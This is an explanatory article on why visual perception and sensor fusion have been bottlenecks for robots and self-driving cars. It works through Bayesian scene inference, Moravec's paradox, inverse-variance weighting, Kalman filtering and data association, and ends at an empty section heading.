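# Sensor fusion and visual perception as bottlenecks for machine intelligence, and when researchers expected them to be solved

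## What are visual perception and sensor fusion, and what would count as solving them?

Visual perception means working out from one or more images what is in a scene, where it is and how it is moving. Sensor fusion means combining readings from several sensors into one estimate that is better than any of them gives alone. A person crossing a road does both at once, using the eyes, ears and balance organs of the inner ear, without noticeable effort. Engineers have found both much harder to build than they look, and researchers long expected them to hold machines back. They matter most visibly in robots and self-driving cars, which have to act on sensor readings, but visual perception also matters for AI systems that only answer questions about pictures.

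### What the sensors measure

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, divides sensors into passive ones, which measure energy already present in their surroundings, and active ones, which emit energy and measure what comes back.

A camera is a passive sensor. Behind its lens is a grid of light-sensitive cells, called pixels, that each record how much light falls on them during the exposure. Of the sensors described here, only the camera captures colour and lettering, so only a camera can read a road sign or tell a red light from a green one. However, an ordinary camera does not record distance, and it depends on existing light, so it works less well in darkness or when the sun is low.

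A lidar is an active sensor that fires laser pulses and times their reflections. If a pulse returns after time t, the distance to the object that reflected it is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) means the object is 30 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Repeating this in many directions produces a cloud of 3D points, by day or night. The points carry no colour, heavy rain and fog degrade them, and lidar units are expensive.

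Radar does much the same with radio waves, which pass through fog, rain and snow far better than laser light does. It is also good at measuring how fast an object is approaching or receding, but it gives only coarse detail. A radar may show that something is 80 metres ahead and closing at 10 metres per second without showing whether it is a car or a motorcycle. The small radars on mobile robots have a shorter range than lidar, according to *From SLAM to Situational Awareness* (2021), a survey of robot perception, but they cost less and can detect transparent surfaces that lidar often misses.

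An inertial sensor measures the motion of the machine that carries it. Its accelerometers measure acceleration and its gyroscopes measure rate of turn, in some robots a thousand times a second. Software adds up the turning to get orientation, subtracts gravity, adds up the remaining acceleration to get speed, and adds up the speed to get position. Each sum also adds up the errors, and engineers call the result drift. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, puts the position estimate 18 metres out after one minute and 1.8 kilometres out after ten. The sensor is accurate over a second or two but needs regular correction from an external source such as satellite positioning or a camera.

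*Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a review of sensor fusion for vehicles, rates the three outward-looking sensors as follows. The ratings are the reviewers' summary judgements, not measurements, but they show why few designers of self-driving cars rely on a single type.

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | High | Medium |
| Colour resolution | High | None | None |
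| Performance in rain | Poor | Medium | High |
| Performance in fog | Poor | Poor | High |
| Performance at night | Medium | High | High |

### The visual tasks, at one junction

Suppose a car stops at a busy junction behind a bus, two cyclists and a parked van, with a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van. Researchers divide the job of understanding the camera's view into several tasks, and a system can be good at one and bad at another.

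Classification gives one label to a whole image. For this picture the label might be "street" or "bus", which would not include the bus's location or the number of cyclists.

Detection means finding every object of certain kinds and putting a box around each. Gammelli and colleagues define the output as a list whose entries each have a box (its position, width and height in the image), a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. One entry here might be a tall, narrow box with the class "pedestrian" and a score of 0.64. The length of the list varies by image, which alone makes detection harder than classification.

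Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a category such as road, pavement or vegetation, which gives the car an outline of the surface it may drive on. Instance segmentation also separates the pixels of individual objects, such as two cyclists, even where they overlap.

Depth estimation assigns a distance to each pixel. A pedestrian may be 12 metres away and a bus behind her 40 metres away, even though they appear side by side in the image.

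Tracking follows each object through successive images. It requires data association, which means deciding, for example, that boxes in two images taken a thirtieth of a second apart mark the same cyclist. Without it, the car detects objects in each image separately and cannot work out which way they are moving.

### Sensor fusion and data fusion

A radar and a camera both detect the bus. The radar estimates its distance accurately but its side-to-side position only vaguely, while the camera does the reverse. Gammelli and colleagues use this pairing to show the purpose of fusion, since the combined estimate is accurate in both directions. The Kalman filter, the classic method for combining such readings over time, gives more weight to the more reliable reading.

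Combining sensors also provides redundancy, because a machine with two sensors measuring the same quantity can detect when one goes wrong. Some pairs provide information that neither sensor could provide alone. For example, software can work out the shape of a scene from a single moving camera but not its size, since a toy street filmed close up looks like a real one filmed from further away. Adding an inertial sensor lets the software work out the scale in metres.

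Data fusion is a wider term than sensor fusion. *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques* (Castanedo, 2013) quotes a well-known definition by Hall and Llinas, whose inputs include both sensor data and "related information from associated databases". A car that checks its camera's reading of a speed-limit sign against a stored map is doing data fusion in this sense. Many authors, however, use the two terms interchangeably.

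Fusion can happen at a low, intermediate or high level, which engineers also call early, intermediate and late fusion. The difference is easiest to see in the notation of Wei and colleagues, slightly simplified. Let D₁ and D₂ be the raw data from two sensors. Let E be the step that extracts features (lists of numbers that summarise patterns in the data, such as edges or surfaces), H the step that turns features into an answer, and G the step that merges. All three levels use the same steps in a different order:

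- Low-level fusion merges raw data before anything else: H(E(G(D₁, D₂))).
- Intermediate fusion extracts features from each sensor, then merges the features: H(G(E(D₁), E(D₂))).
- High-level fusion lets each sensor's own software reach a conclusion, then merges the conclusions: G(H(E(D₁)), H(E(D₂))).

The order matters in practice. Suppose that at dusk the pedestrian is a faint smudge in the camera image and a weak echo on the radar. If each sensor's software discards its weak signal, high-level fusion has nothing left to merge, whereas low-level fusion might have combined the two signals. But low-level fusion depends on calibration, meaning exact knowledge of each sensor's position, angle and timing, and it may fail altogether when one sensor drops out. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of sensing for autonomous vehicles, lists robustness to missing data as the advantage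 of high-level fusion, and low spatial precision and contradictory decisions as its disadvantages. Intermediate fusion is a compromise, and Wei and colleagues call it the most widely used approach at present. The boundaries between the levels are blurry. For example, PointPainting attaches the category of each camera pixel to the matching lidar point, and specialists disagree about whether that is low-level or intermediate fusion.

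The JDL model, a popular model from the American military, also has "levels", but they rank questions instead of stages of processing. As Castanedo describes them, level 0 cleans up the incoming signals, level 1 identifies and tracks objects, level 2 works out the situation, level 3 assesses threats and likely outcomes, and level 4 manages the sensors and the process itself. Most of what engineers call perception in a car falls within levels 0 and 1. "High-level fusion" in the JDL sense starts at level 2, so merging two finished lists of detected objects does not qualify.

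### Some machine-learning terms

Nearly all current systems for these visual tasks are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions built from layers of simple arithmetic. A network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training automatically adjusts these parameters, over many examples, until the outputs come close to the right answers, so nobody has to write a rule for what a bicycle looks like.

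A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which lets researchers compare systems. A human baseline is the score people get on the same items under stated conditions. Benchmark scores carry over to real use only as far as the real data resemble the test data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use.

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text as output. A user can give it a photograph of the junction and ask whether the pedestrian has noticed the bus, a question that none of the tasks above covers.

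### Bottlenecks, and four meanings of "solved"

A bottleneck is a part whose weakness limits the whole system, however good the other parts are. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that may have to limit its top speed because its obstacle sensor updates too slowly. At 20 metres per second, with ten readings a second, the robot travels two metres between readings. Improving the planner or motor would not make higher speeds safe, but a faster sensor would, until something else became the limit.

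This suggests a way to test a claim that perception is the bottleneck. Researchers would improve perception alone and see whether the whole system gets better, then improve everything else and see whether performance stays about the same. The test is harder to run on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network turns sensor readings directly into actions, because they have no separate perception part to swap out.

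Forecasts that perception will be "solved" by some date are hard to score, because people use the word for at least four different achievements:

1. Benchmark parity: a system scores as well as people on one particular benchmark.
2. Everyday parity: it does as well as people under all ordinary conditions, including bad weather, odd angles and objects that are rare in its training data.
3. Unsupervised reliability: it is right often enough, and fails safely enough, to act with nobody checking.
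4. Usable cost: it does the job with hardware, power and delay that the application can afford.

The two kinds of parity use a human score as the threshold, but the threshold for unsupervised reliability depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A robot vacuum cleaner can be useful even if it misjudges a chair leg every day, whereas a car has to be far more reliable around pedestrians. Usable cost applies to all the other criteria, since any of them might be met in a laboratory years before it can be met in a product.

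### Road signs: better than people in 2012, unreliable in 2026

Traffic sign recognition shows how far apart these achievements can be. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) described a group of neural networks that sorted photographs of German road signs into 43 types. The group exceeded benchmark parity, making 68 errors on roughly 12,600 test images, while people made twice as many. *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (2015) reports accuracies of 99.46% for those networks and 98.84% for people. The gap was wider on speed-limit signs, where the networks scored 99.47% and people scored 98.32%.

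Within a few years, systems became small enough for practical use. Published counts for the 2012 system range from 38.5 million to 90 million parameters. *MicronNet* (2018) still matched human accuracy, reaching 98.9% with 0.51 million parameters, although a version using simpler arithmetic fell to 98.0%.

The benchmark, however, left out most of the task. Every photograph contained exactly one sign, the annotations marked a box around it, and the 2012 networks processed only what was inside the box. They did classification but not detection, so they could not find a sign in the whole view from a windscreen, let alone decide whether it applied to the car's lane. The system that beat people on the benchmark therefore could not have acted unsupervised.

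Products that attempt the whole job are now common. Since 2024 the European Union has required every new car to have intelligent speed assistance, which works out the current limit and alerts the driver. It combines camera and GPS data, so it is also a small, everyday example of sensor fusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, published tests of these systems in June 2026. The MG ZS displayed the wrong limit one time in four, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that every car tested displayed limits that do not legally exist in Britain, including 5 and 100 mph. If a car's cruise control obeys the displayed limit, such a reading could cause sudden braking or acceleration.

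The MG's figure is not directly comparable with the 99.46% from 2012 because it comes from different software on a harder task, is the worst result Auto Express reports, and may include errors caused by position data rather than sign reading. It also can't show whether these systems match human drivers in everyday conditions, which would require testing people on the same roads. The manufacturers' own warnings are better evidence on that question. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page of its owner's manual, lists dirt, rain, snow, fog, shadows, signs between a main road and an exit, and signs attached to other vehicles. Most drivers handle several of these easily.

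European law treats intelligent speed assistance as an aid to a human driver. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, describes the system as "best-effort", holds the driver responsible at all times, and does not require self-driving levels of capability. ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* explains that drivers must be able to override the system and switch it off for the journey. According to the supplier Mobileye, a car passes the 400-kilometre approval drive only if it determines the speed limit correctly on at least 90% of the distance and at least 80% on each type of road, so a system could be wrong for 40 kilometres and still pass. That is a reasonable standard for a dashboard warning, but a car with nobody at the wheel would have to get those 40 kilometres right as well, or at least detect that its reading was unreliable and slow down.

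## Why is it hard to work out a scene from an image?

The light that reaches a camera or an eye does not contain enough information to determine what scene it came from. A person or a machine has to fill in the rest from what it already knows about the world, and people know a great deal. A shadow or a patch of dirt on a road sign can make a car's sign reader fail while hardly affecting a driver, although the camera and the eye receive much the same light.

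### One image, many scenes

Graphics software can calculate the brightness of every pixel in an image from the scene's shapes, materials, lighting and camera position. Vision has to work backwards from the pixels to the scene, which is why researchers call it an inverse problem. Many different scenes can produce the same image. Mamassian, Landy and Maloney (2002), in *Bayesian Modelling of Visual Perception*, give the example of a simple line drawing that is consistent with infinitely many solid shapes, although people usually report only two.

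Size is the simplest example of the problem. An object of height H at distance Z spans fH/Z pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.8-metre person 18 metres away spans 1,000 × 1.8 / 18 = 100 pixels. A 3.6-metre statue 36 metres away and a 90-centimetre toddler 9 metres away also span 100 pixels. The image gives the ratio of height to distance, here one to ten, but not the height or distance itself.

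Brightness has the same ambiguity. The light that leaves a matt surface is the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction it reflects. White paper in the shade might reflect 80% of 100 units, and dark grey card in the sun might reflect 20% of 400 units. Both send 80 units to the camera, which records the same value for each. Adelson notes in *Lightness Perception and Lightness Illusions* that a grey surface may send out much more light in the sun than in the shade and still look grey to people, so the visual system must somehow discount the lighting.

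### How prior knowledge picks one scene

The German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the nineteenth century that people resolve such ambiguities by unconscious inference from what they know about scenes. Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille (2004), in *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*, express his idea with Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability. For a scene S and an image I,

p(S | I) = p(I | S) × p(S) / p(I).

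The prior, p(S), is the probability of the scene before the image is considered. The likelihood, p(I | S), is the probability of the image if the scene were real. Multiplying the two and dividing by the overall probability of such an image gives the posterior, p(S | I), the probability of the scene given the image.

If the outline of the figure 100 pixels tall fits a person at 18 metres and a statue at 36 metres equally well, the likelihoods are equal and the relative probability of the two depends only on the prior. If people in that position outnumber such statues by 999 to 1 on ordinary streets, the probability that the figure is a person is 99.9%.

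New evidence can overturn this. Suppose only one pedestrian in 50 would stay still for ten seconds, while every statue would. If the figure stays still that long, the odds that it is a person fall from 999:1 to about 20:1. If it stays still for a minute, and only one pedestrian in 5,000 would do that, the odds become about 5:1 in favour of a statue.

Even then, a car should not drive at it. The chance that it is a person is still about 17%, and hitting a person is far worse than braking for a statue. Kersten and colleagues therefore include how serious each kind of error is in the calculation, so the best decision depends on the task as well as the probabilities.

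When the unknown is a quantity, the answer is usually a compromise between what the image suggests and what the observer already knows. Mamassian and colleagues imagine a demon who draws an angle on a clear sheet, spins the sheet about a horizontal axis and asks an observer what the angle was. Tilting the sheet can only make the angle look wider. If it looks like 135 degrees, the likelihood is highest for a true angle of 135. But if the observer knows that the demon prefers angles near 90 degrees, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30, the most probable answer is about 125. A stronger preference would move the answer closer to 90.

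The same knowledge misleads when the scene is unusual. A system that assumes adult height will place the toddler at 18 metres, twice the true distance, and so overestimate how much room the car has to stop. Pilots make a similar mistake with runways. From the cockpit, a narrow runway looks like a normal one seen from higher up, so the pilot comes in too low. In an experiment published in the *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, pilots practised simulated approaches to a runway 75, 150 or 300 feet wide and then tried other widths. Practice on a wide runway led them to approach narrower ones at a lower angle, and practice on a narrow runway had the opposite effect. Both effects grew as the pilots got closer to the runway.

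Optical illusions often work this way too. People tend to assume that light comes from above, which helps them tell bumps from hollows by their shading, but an upside-down photograph of a crater can look like a hill. The checker-shadow illusion shows a chequerboard with a shadow across it. A square in the shadow looks white and one outside it looks black, although both are the same grey on the page. Viewers arguably judge the squares in the scene correctly and are mistaken only about the shade of the ink. Kersten and colleagues point out that even an ideal observer, which makes the best possible guesses on average, would "see" some illusions. A machine with good priors will therefore also make mistakes, and more of them wherever the world differs from its training data.

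### Why nobody can list the cases by hand

The image of an object varies with viewing angle as well as with height, distance and lighting. From the side, a bicycle looks like two circles and a frame, but from directly behind it is little more than a vertical line. Kersten and colleagues show that moving the light can change the pixels in a picture of a face more than substituting another person's face does. Objects can also hide one another, which researchers call occlusion. At the junction, the parked van hides all of the pedestrian at first and then only her legs.

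Soft objects also change shape. Il Post's *Una cosa che i robot proprio non sanno fare* (2026), an Italian newspaper article on why robots struggle to fold laundry, quotes the roboticist David Held, who says the challenge is the many folds that can form, not the fabric itself. A person can find the sleeve of a crumpled shirt they have never seen before, but a robot that looks for a preset point on the cloth and makes a preset movement often folds it poorly, because the cloth deforms in ways its program did not account for. Finally, members of a category differ from one another. A folding chair, an armchair and a bar stool are all seats, but they share few lines or surfaces.

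These variations multiply. If a pedestrian could appear from 20 viewpoints, under 20 kinds of lighting, with 20 degrees of occlusion, in 20 poses and in 20 combinations of build and clothing, that would make 20⁵, or 3.2 million, cases. Two pedestrians would make about ten trillion. In Bayesian terms, a system that only needs to know whether a pedestrian is present (S₁) has to add up the probabilities over everything that it does not need to know (S₂):

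p(S₁, I) = Σ p(S₁, S₂, I), summing over all values of S₂.

Hand-written rules do not solve this problem, because each fix to a rule creates new exceptions. A programmer might define a pedestrian as an upright shape with a head above two legs. That rule misses a wheelchair user, a man in a long coat and the woman behind the van, but accepts a shop-window dummy and a poster of a person on the side of a bus.

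Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes how the expert systems of the 1980s, which used rules supplied by human experts, failed in new situations because the experts relied on knowledge they were not aware of using. Vision is an extreme case, since hardly anyone can explain how they recognise a friend's face. Researchers eventually made progress by having machines learn from examples instead of written rules, but the examples still have to cover the situations the machine will face.

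### Moravec's paradox

Researchers long underestimated the problem because people see without effort. Moravec's paradox, named after the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are comparatively easy to automate, while tasks a one-year-old can manage, such as seeing and moving about, are very hard. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec recalls that by 1965 computers could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

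Moravec attributed the gap to evolution. Survival has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have become efficient at both. Every human and most animals share these skills, so people do not find them impressive. The kind of rational thought that chess requires is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the parts of the brain that do it are poorly organised for it. People are "not very good at it", so a machine does not have to be very good to compete. By contrast, he estimated that matching the retina alone would take a supercomputer. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the same argument, describing chess as computationally easy and merely hard for humans.

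The observation was a fair description of 1991, but it has held up less well as a general law. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a critical essay from January 2026, objects that nobody has tested it on a representative set of tasks. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and machines, and predicting stock prices is hard for both. Researchers rarely discuss such tasks, because the easy ones are dull and the hard ones are hopeless. The tasks they do discuss are mostly ones on which people and machines differ, so the pattern may come partly from how the tasks were selected.

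The essay also notes that vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, sharply improved object recognition around 2012. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) goes further and describes perception as the obstacle that held back autonomous machines for decades, until machine learning brought "near-human proficiency". That description seems generous for everyday conditions, given how the speed-limit systems performed on British roads in 2026, but it is much closer to the truth than Moravec's 1988 phrase, "difficult or impossible".

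The reasoning half has had a mixed history. The January essay argues that the early reasoning programs worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules, and that open-ended reasoning, such as in law or scientific research, was still unsolved. *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had published more than 300 mathematical results from its systems, as well as the solution of a long-standing problem about the equations of fluid flow. These results weaken the objection considerably for mathematics. They are weaker evidence about law, because software can check a proof but not the quality of a legal argument, and the essay suggests that the lack of such checks limits machine reasoning.

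Whether computers could reason before they could see depends on which task represents each ability. Computers played good checkers in the 1960s, matched people at some visual tasks in the 2010s and solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026.

The claim about movement has held up better. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) observes that nearly all the visible progress in AI is in work done inside a computer, and that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that the public can try. However, Malik reports in a February 2026 seminar abstract, *Robot Learning, With Inspiration From Child Development*, that humanoid robots have now walked in a variety of challenging environments, but still treats sufficient reliability across widely varying environments as the goal.

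The evolutionary explanation is plausible but needs refining. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that a skill's age alone cannot explain why machines find it hard, because basic communication is an old skill and computers exchange data far faster than people do. The skill must also have been under strong selection for most of that time, as sight presumably was. Erdil adds that the genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes to describe. Evolution can therefore only have supplied a good design and a good way of learning, rather than a finished visual system, and each child has to learn the rest.

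*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, since it builds on abilities that animals developed much earlier. The essay also denies that the paradox can predict anything. However, Erdil forecast in December 2024 that the abstract parts of mathematics and research would be automated before plumbing or surgery, and progress in mathematics has so far fit the forecast. This is some evidence that the paradox can predict, but it is a single forecast, and Erdil called the picture speculative.

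### The fallacy of the successful first step

Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, agrees that early researchers misjudged the difficulty of vision because people see unconsciously. The usual example is MIT's Summer Vision Project of 1966, which assigned students much of the field as a summer's work. But in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Jitendra Malik*), he described a mistake that even people who know vision is hard still make, the "fallacy of the successful first step". He said that in many vision problems you can get 50% of the solution in a minute and 90% in a day, but 99% may take five years and 99.99% may not come in your lifetime.

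The phrase has a forerunner in "first-step fallacy", a term Mitchell credits to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it for the belief that any success on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Malik's version is about a single task, where the first step is progress but gives little indication of how long the rest will take. Moravec made the same observation in 1991, writing that each fashionable method produced "simple showcase demonstrations" and then bogged down on real problems.

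Working out a scene from an image is hard because situations have a long tail. A few kinds are common, and a huge number of others are each rare but together occur often. Suppose road scenes come in a million kinds, and the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. The most common 750 kinds would then account for half of all scenes. Covering 90% would take about 237,000 kinds, and covering 99% about 866,000. Examples of the rarer kinds would also be harder to find. The 750th most common kind would appear once in about 11,000 scenes, and the 866,000th once in about 12 million.

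Real scenes may not follow this pattern, and a learning system does not have to learn every kind of scene separately, since what it learns about bicycles helps with scooters. How much the rare kinds matter therefore depends on how well the system can apply what it has learned to new scenes. Malik gave the example of a truck whose back opens and drops junk on the road. A new driver can respond sensibly without having practised this, because by 16 she has had years to learn how objects look and move. Malik thinks she learned most of this by the age of two. She needs driving lessons mainly to learn to control the car and handle typical traffic. The vision systems of 2020 needed far more data to learn how objects look and move. Malik said his Tesla responded wrongly to a skateboarder because it could not predict that a skateboarder would move differently from a pedestrian.

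Rare cases matter little in an image search, but a car that processes ten images a second and misreads one in 10,000 makes a mistake about every 17 minutes. Most such mistakes would be harmless or corrected by the next image, but those caused by a strange object tend to last as long as the object is in view.

Malik said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he was pessimistic about fully autonomous driving in the near future because, as a rule of thumb, perhaps 0.01% of cases would call for sophisticated reasoning. Driverless cars have since arrived on public roads, and *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* describes them as already much safer than human drivers. However, Malik's doubt was about driving under all conditions, and an operator can avoid some of the rare, hard cases by choosing the streets and weather in which its cars drive.

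## Why is it hard to combine several sensors, and how is it done?

A single image leaves the distance to a pedestrian ambiguous, but a radar or lidar can measure it directly. Combining readings from two sensors takes a few lines of arithmetic if their errors are unrelated, both readings refer to the same object at the same moment, and both sensors are working. Sensor fusion is hard mainly because these conditions are often not met.

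### Weighting each sensor by its accuracy

Suppose a camera puts the car ahead at 52 metres and a radar puts it at 50. The camera's errors have a standard deviation of 4 metres (a variance of 16), and the radar's have a standard deviation of 1 metre (a variance of 1). Neither sensor reads too high or too low on average, and their errors are independent.

If the fused estimate gives the camera a weight of w and the radar the remaining 1 − w, its variance is

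V = w²C + (1 − w)²R,

where C is the camera's variance and R is the radar's. V is smallest where its slope, 2wC − 2(1 − w)R, equals zero. Solving for w gives

w = R / (C + R) = (1/C) / (1/C + 1/R).

Each sensor's weight is therefore proportional to one divided by its variance, so statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting. Here the camera's weight is 1/17 and the radar's is 16/17, so the fused distance is (52 + 16 × 50)/17 = 50.12 metres. Its variance is CR/(C + R) = 16/17, or 0.94, and its standard deviation is 0.97 metres.

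A plain average would give 51 metres with a standard deviation of 2.06 metres, about twice that of the radar alone. Even with the best weights, adding the camera reduces the radar's standard deviation by only 3%. The gain is largest when the sensors are about equally good. Two independent radars like this one would reduce the standard deviation to 0.71 metres.

### The Kalman filter

Cars move, so software also has to combine readings taken at different times, usually with the Kalman filter. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán described it in 1960, and the Apollo spacecraft used it for navigation. The filter alternates between two steps, predict and update.

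The predict step uses a model of how things move to carry the last estimate forward. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, shows how much such a model can help. If something was in Shanghai an hour ago and nothing else is known about it, it could be anywhere. If it is an aeroplane, it must be somewhere in east Asia, and if it has been flying west, it is probably near Wuhan. No model is exact, so this step increases the estimate's variance by an amount that engineers usually call Q.

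The update step combines the prediction with a new measurement. If the predicted distance is x with variance P, and a sensor measures z with variance R, the filter calculates

K = P / (P + R),
new estimate = x + K(z − x),
new variance = (1 − K)P.

K is the gain, the fraction of the gap between prediction and measurement that the filter closes. Suppose the prediction is 52 metres with a variance of 16, and the radar measures 50 with a variance of 1. The gain is 16/17, the new estimate is 52 − (16/17) × 2 = 50.12 metres, and the new variance is 16/17. These match the earlier results because the update step is inverse-variance weighting with the prediction in place of the camera.

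If the gap to the car ahead is closing at 10 metres per second, the predicted gap a tenth of a second later is 49.12 metres. Adding a Q of 0.25, in case the driver brakes or accelerates, raises the variance to 1.19. If the radar then measures 49.4 metres, the gain is 0.54 and the estimate becomes 49.27 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.74. This estimate is already more precise than any single radar reading. The software needs to store only the latest estimate and its variance.

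In practice, a filter estimates several quantities at once, such as position and speed in each direction. Instead of one variance, it keeps a covariance matrix, a table that also records how the errors in different quantities are correlated. This lets a distance reading also correct the speed estimate. If the car ahead is nearer than predicted, the gap is probably also closing faster than estimated.

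The filter also needs a measurement model, a formula for what a sensor should read in a given situation. Li's example is a robot at position (x, y) that measures its distance r to a landmark at (x_L, y_L):

r = √((x − x_L)² + (y − y_L)²).

One such reading only places the robot somewhere on a circle around the landmark, so the robot needs other readings or a prediction to narrow down its position. The formula is also nonlinear, but the basic Kalman filter assumes linear formulas, so engineers use approximate versions of the filter for most robots. They often have to estimate Q and R by trial and error.

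### Errors that sensors share

Suppose a car estimates the distance to an obstacle with a variance of 1 square metre and radios the estimate to a second car, which sends it back. If the first car's software treats the reply as new evidence, inverse-variance weighting gives a variance of (1 × 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The true variance is still 1, because the reply contains no new information. If the software counted the same estimate ten times, it would calculate a standard deviation of 32 centimetres when the true one is 1 metre.

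Errors can also be partly shared. Two detection programs that use the same camera are both affected by its glare, and two cars that navigate by the same map share its mistakes. If two estimates each have a variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of ρ, which is often unknown, their average has a variance of (1 + ρ)/2. This is 0.5 for independent errors, 0.9 for a correlation of 0.8 and 1 for exact copies.

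Covariance intersection is a cautious way to fuse estimates when the correlation is unknown. Given estimates a and b with variances A and B, it chooses a number ω between 0 and 1 and calculates

1/P = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B,
x = P × (ωa/A + (1 − ω)b/B).

The shares ω and 1 − ω add up to one, so a copied estimate adds no evidence. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1, which fuse into an estimate whose variance is also 1. For a single quantity, the method can do no better than keep the more accurate estimate, so it would use the radar's 50 metres and ignore the camera.

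Covariance intersection is more useful when A and B are covariance matrices for several quantities. Suppose the radar has a variance of 1 in distance and 16 from side to side, and the camera has the reverse. With ω at one half, the method gives a variance of 1.88 in both directions. This is much better overall than either sensor alone, although the fused distance is less certain than the radar's own. If the engineers had known that the errors were independent, they could have achieved a variance of 0.94, about half as much.

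*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains why the result is safe. If an ellipse represents the uncertainty of each estimate, the ellipse of the best possible fused estimate always lies within the overlap of the two original ellipses, whatever the correlation. Covariance intersection produces an ellipse that contains the whole overlap. This works only if the original variances were not too small. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) describes such methods as replacing a variance that nobody can compute with a bound that is computable but too pessimistic. Where engineers can measure the correlation, they can avoid that pessimism.

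### Deciding which reading belongs to which object

Weighting two readings makes sense only if both come from the same object. Suppose software keeps a track, or running estimate, for each of ten road users, and the radar returns ten detections. The tracks and detections can be paired one-to-one in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways. If the radar can also miss objects and produce false alarms, the number of possibilities rises to about 235 million. A wrong pairing can be worse than no reading, because it may move a cyclist's track towards a bus while reducing the track's calculated variance.

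Gating removes implausible pairings. For each track, the software predicts what the sensor should measure and ignores detections too far from that prediction, often those more than three standard deviations away. If the prediction is 50 metres and the combined variance of prediction and measurement is 2, the gate extends 4.2 metres either way. Detections at 48 and 51 metres are still candidates, but one at 63 is not. If each track has two candidates left, at most 1,024 of the 3.6 million pairings remain.

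The simplest systems then choose the pairing with the smallest total mismatch, which a standard algorithm can find without checking every possibility. This works well when objects are far apart. But when two cyclists ride close together, the chosen pairing may easily be wrong, and the software keeps no record that the choice was uncertain.

Joint probabilistic data association calculates the probability of every plausible set of pairings between tracks and detections, then updates each track with a weighted average of the detections instead of choosing one set. Suppose the software predicts one cyclist at 10 metres and another at 12, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the detections are at 10.5 and 11.5. If both detections are genuine, there is an 88% probability that each cyclist produced the detection closer to its predicted position, and a 12% probability that they are swapped.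 The first cyclist's track therefore uses 0.88 × 10.5 + 0.12 × 11.5 = 10.62 metres, and the second's uses 11.38. The software also increases the variances because the pairing is uncertain.

This method can gradually merge the tracks of cyclists who stay close together. In the example, the detections were a metre apart, but the averages are only 76 centimetres apart.

Multiple hypothesis tracking postpones the decision instead. It keeps several complete explanations of the data, such as "the cyclists passed each other" and "the cyclists turned back", and updates each one as new readings arrive. Once the cyclists separate, one explanation may require an impossible swerve, and the software can drop it. But with two options per reading and ten readings a second, the number of explanations grows to 1,024 after one second and about a million after two. The software therefore has to discard unlikely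 ones early and will occasionally discard the correct one. A car may also have to brake before the later readings arrive.

### Errors in alignment and timing

Data from different sensors must also be aligned in space and time. If the camera's data arrive 50 milliseconds late and the software treats them as current, a car moving at 30 metres per second appears 1.5 metres from its true position. If a camera's mounting is misaligned by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears 87 centimetres to one side.

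These are constant errors, or biases, and inverse-variance weighting does not correct them. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the random error tenfold but does not reduce the 1.5-metre offset. The calculated variance still shrinks, so the estimate appears increasingly certain even though it is wrong. A timing error can also cause a wrong pairing, because the offset can put a detection outside its own gate or inside another object's.

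Timing would need care even with perfect clocks, because sensors and programs run at different rates. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe, object detection processes about 30 images a second, but the 3D map updates only about twice a second, so the map can be half a second old when the planner uses it.

Engineers usually stamp each reading with the time it was measured, not the time it arrived, and use the predict step to bring older readings up to date. To calibrate the sensors' positions and angles, they have several sensors observe the same target and adjust the assumed values until the measurements agree. Heat, vibration and minor collisions can move a sensor afterwards, so some systems keep estimating its position and angle as additional unknowns while driving.

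### When a sensor is simply wrong

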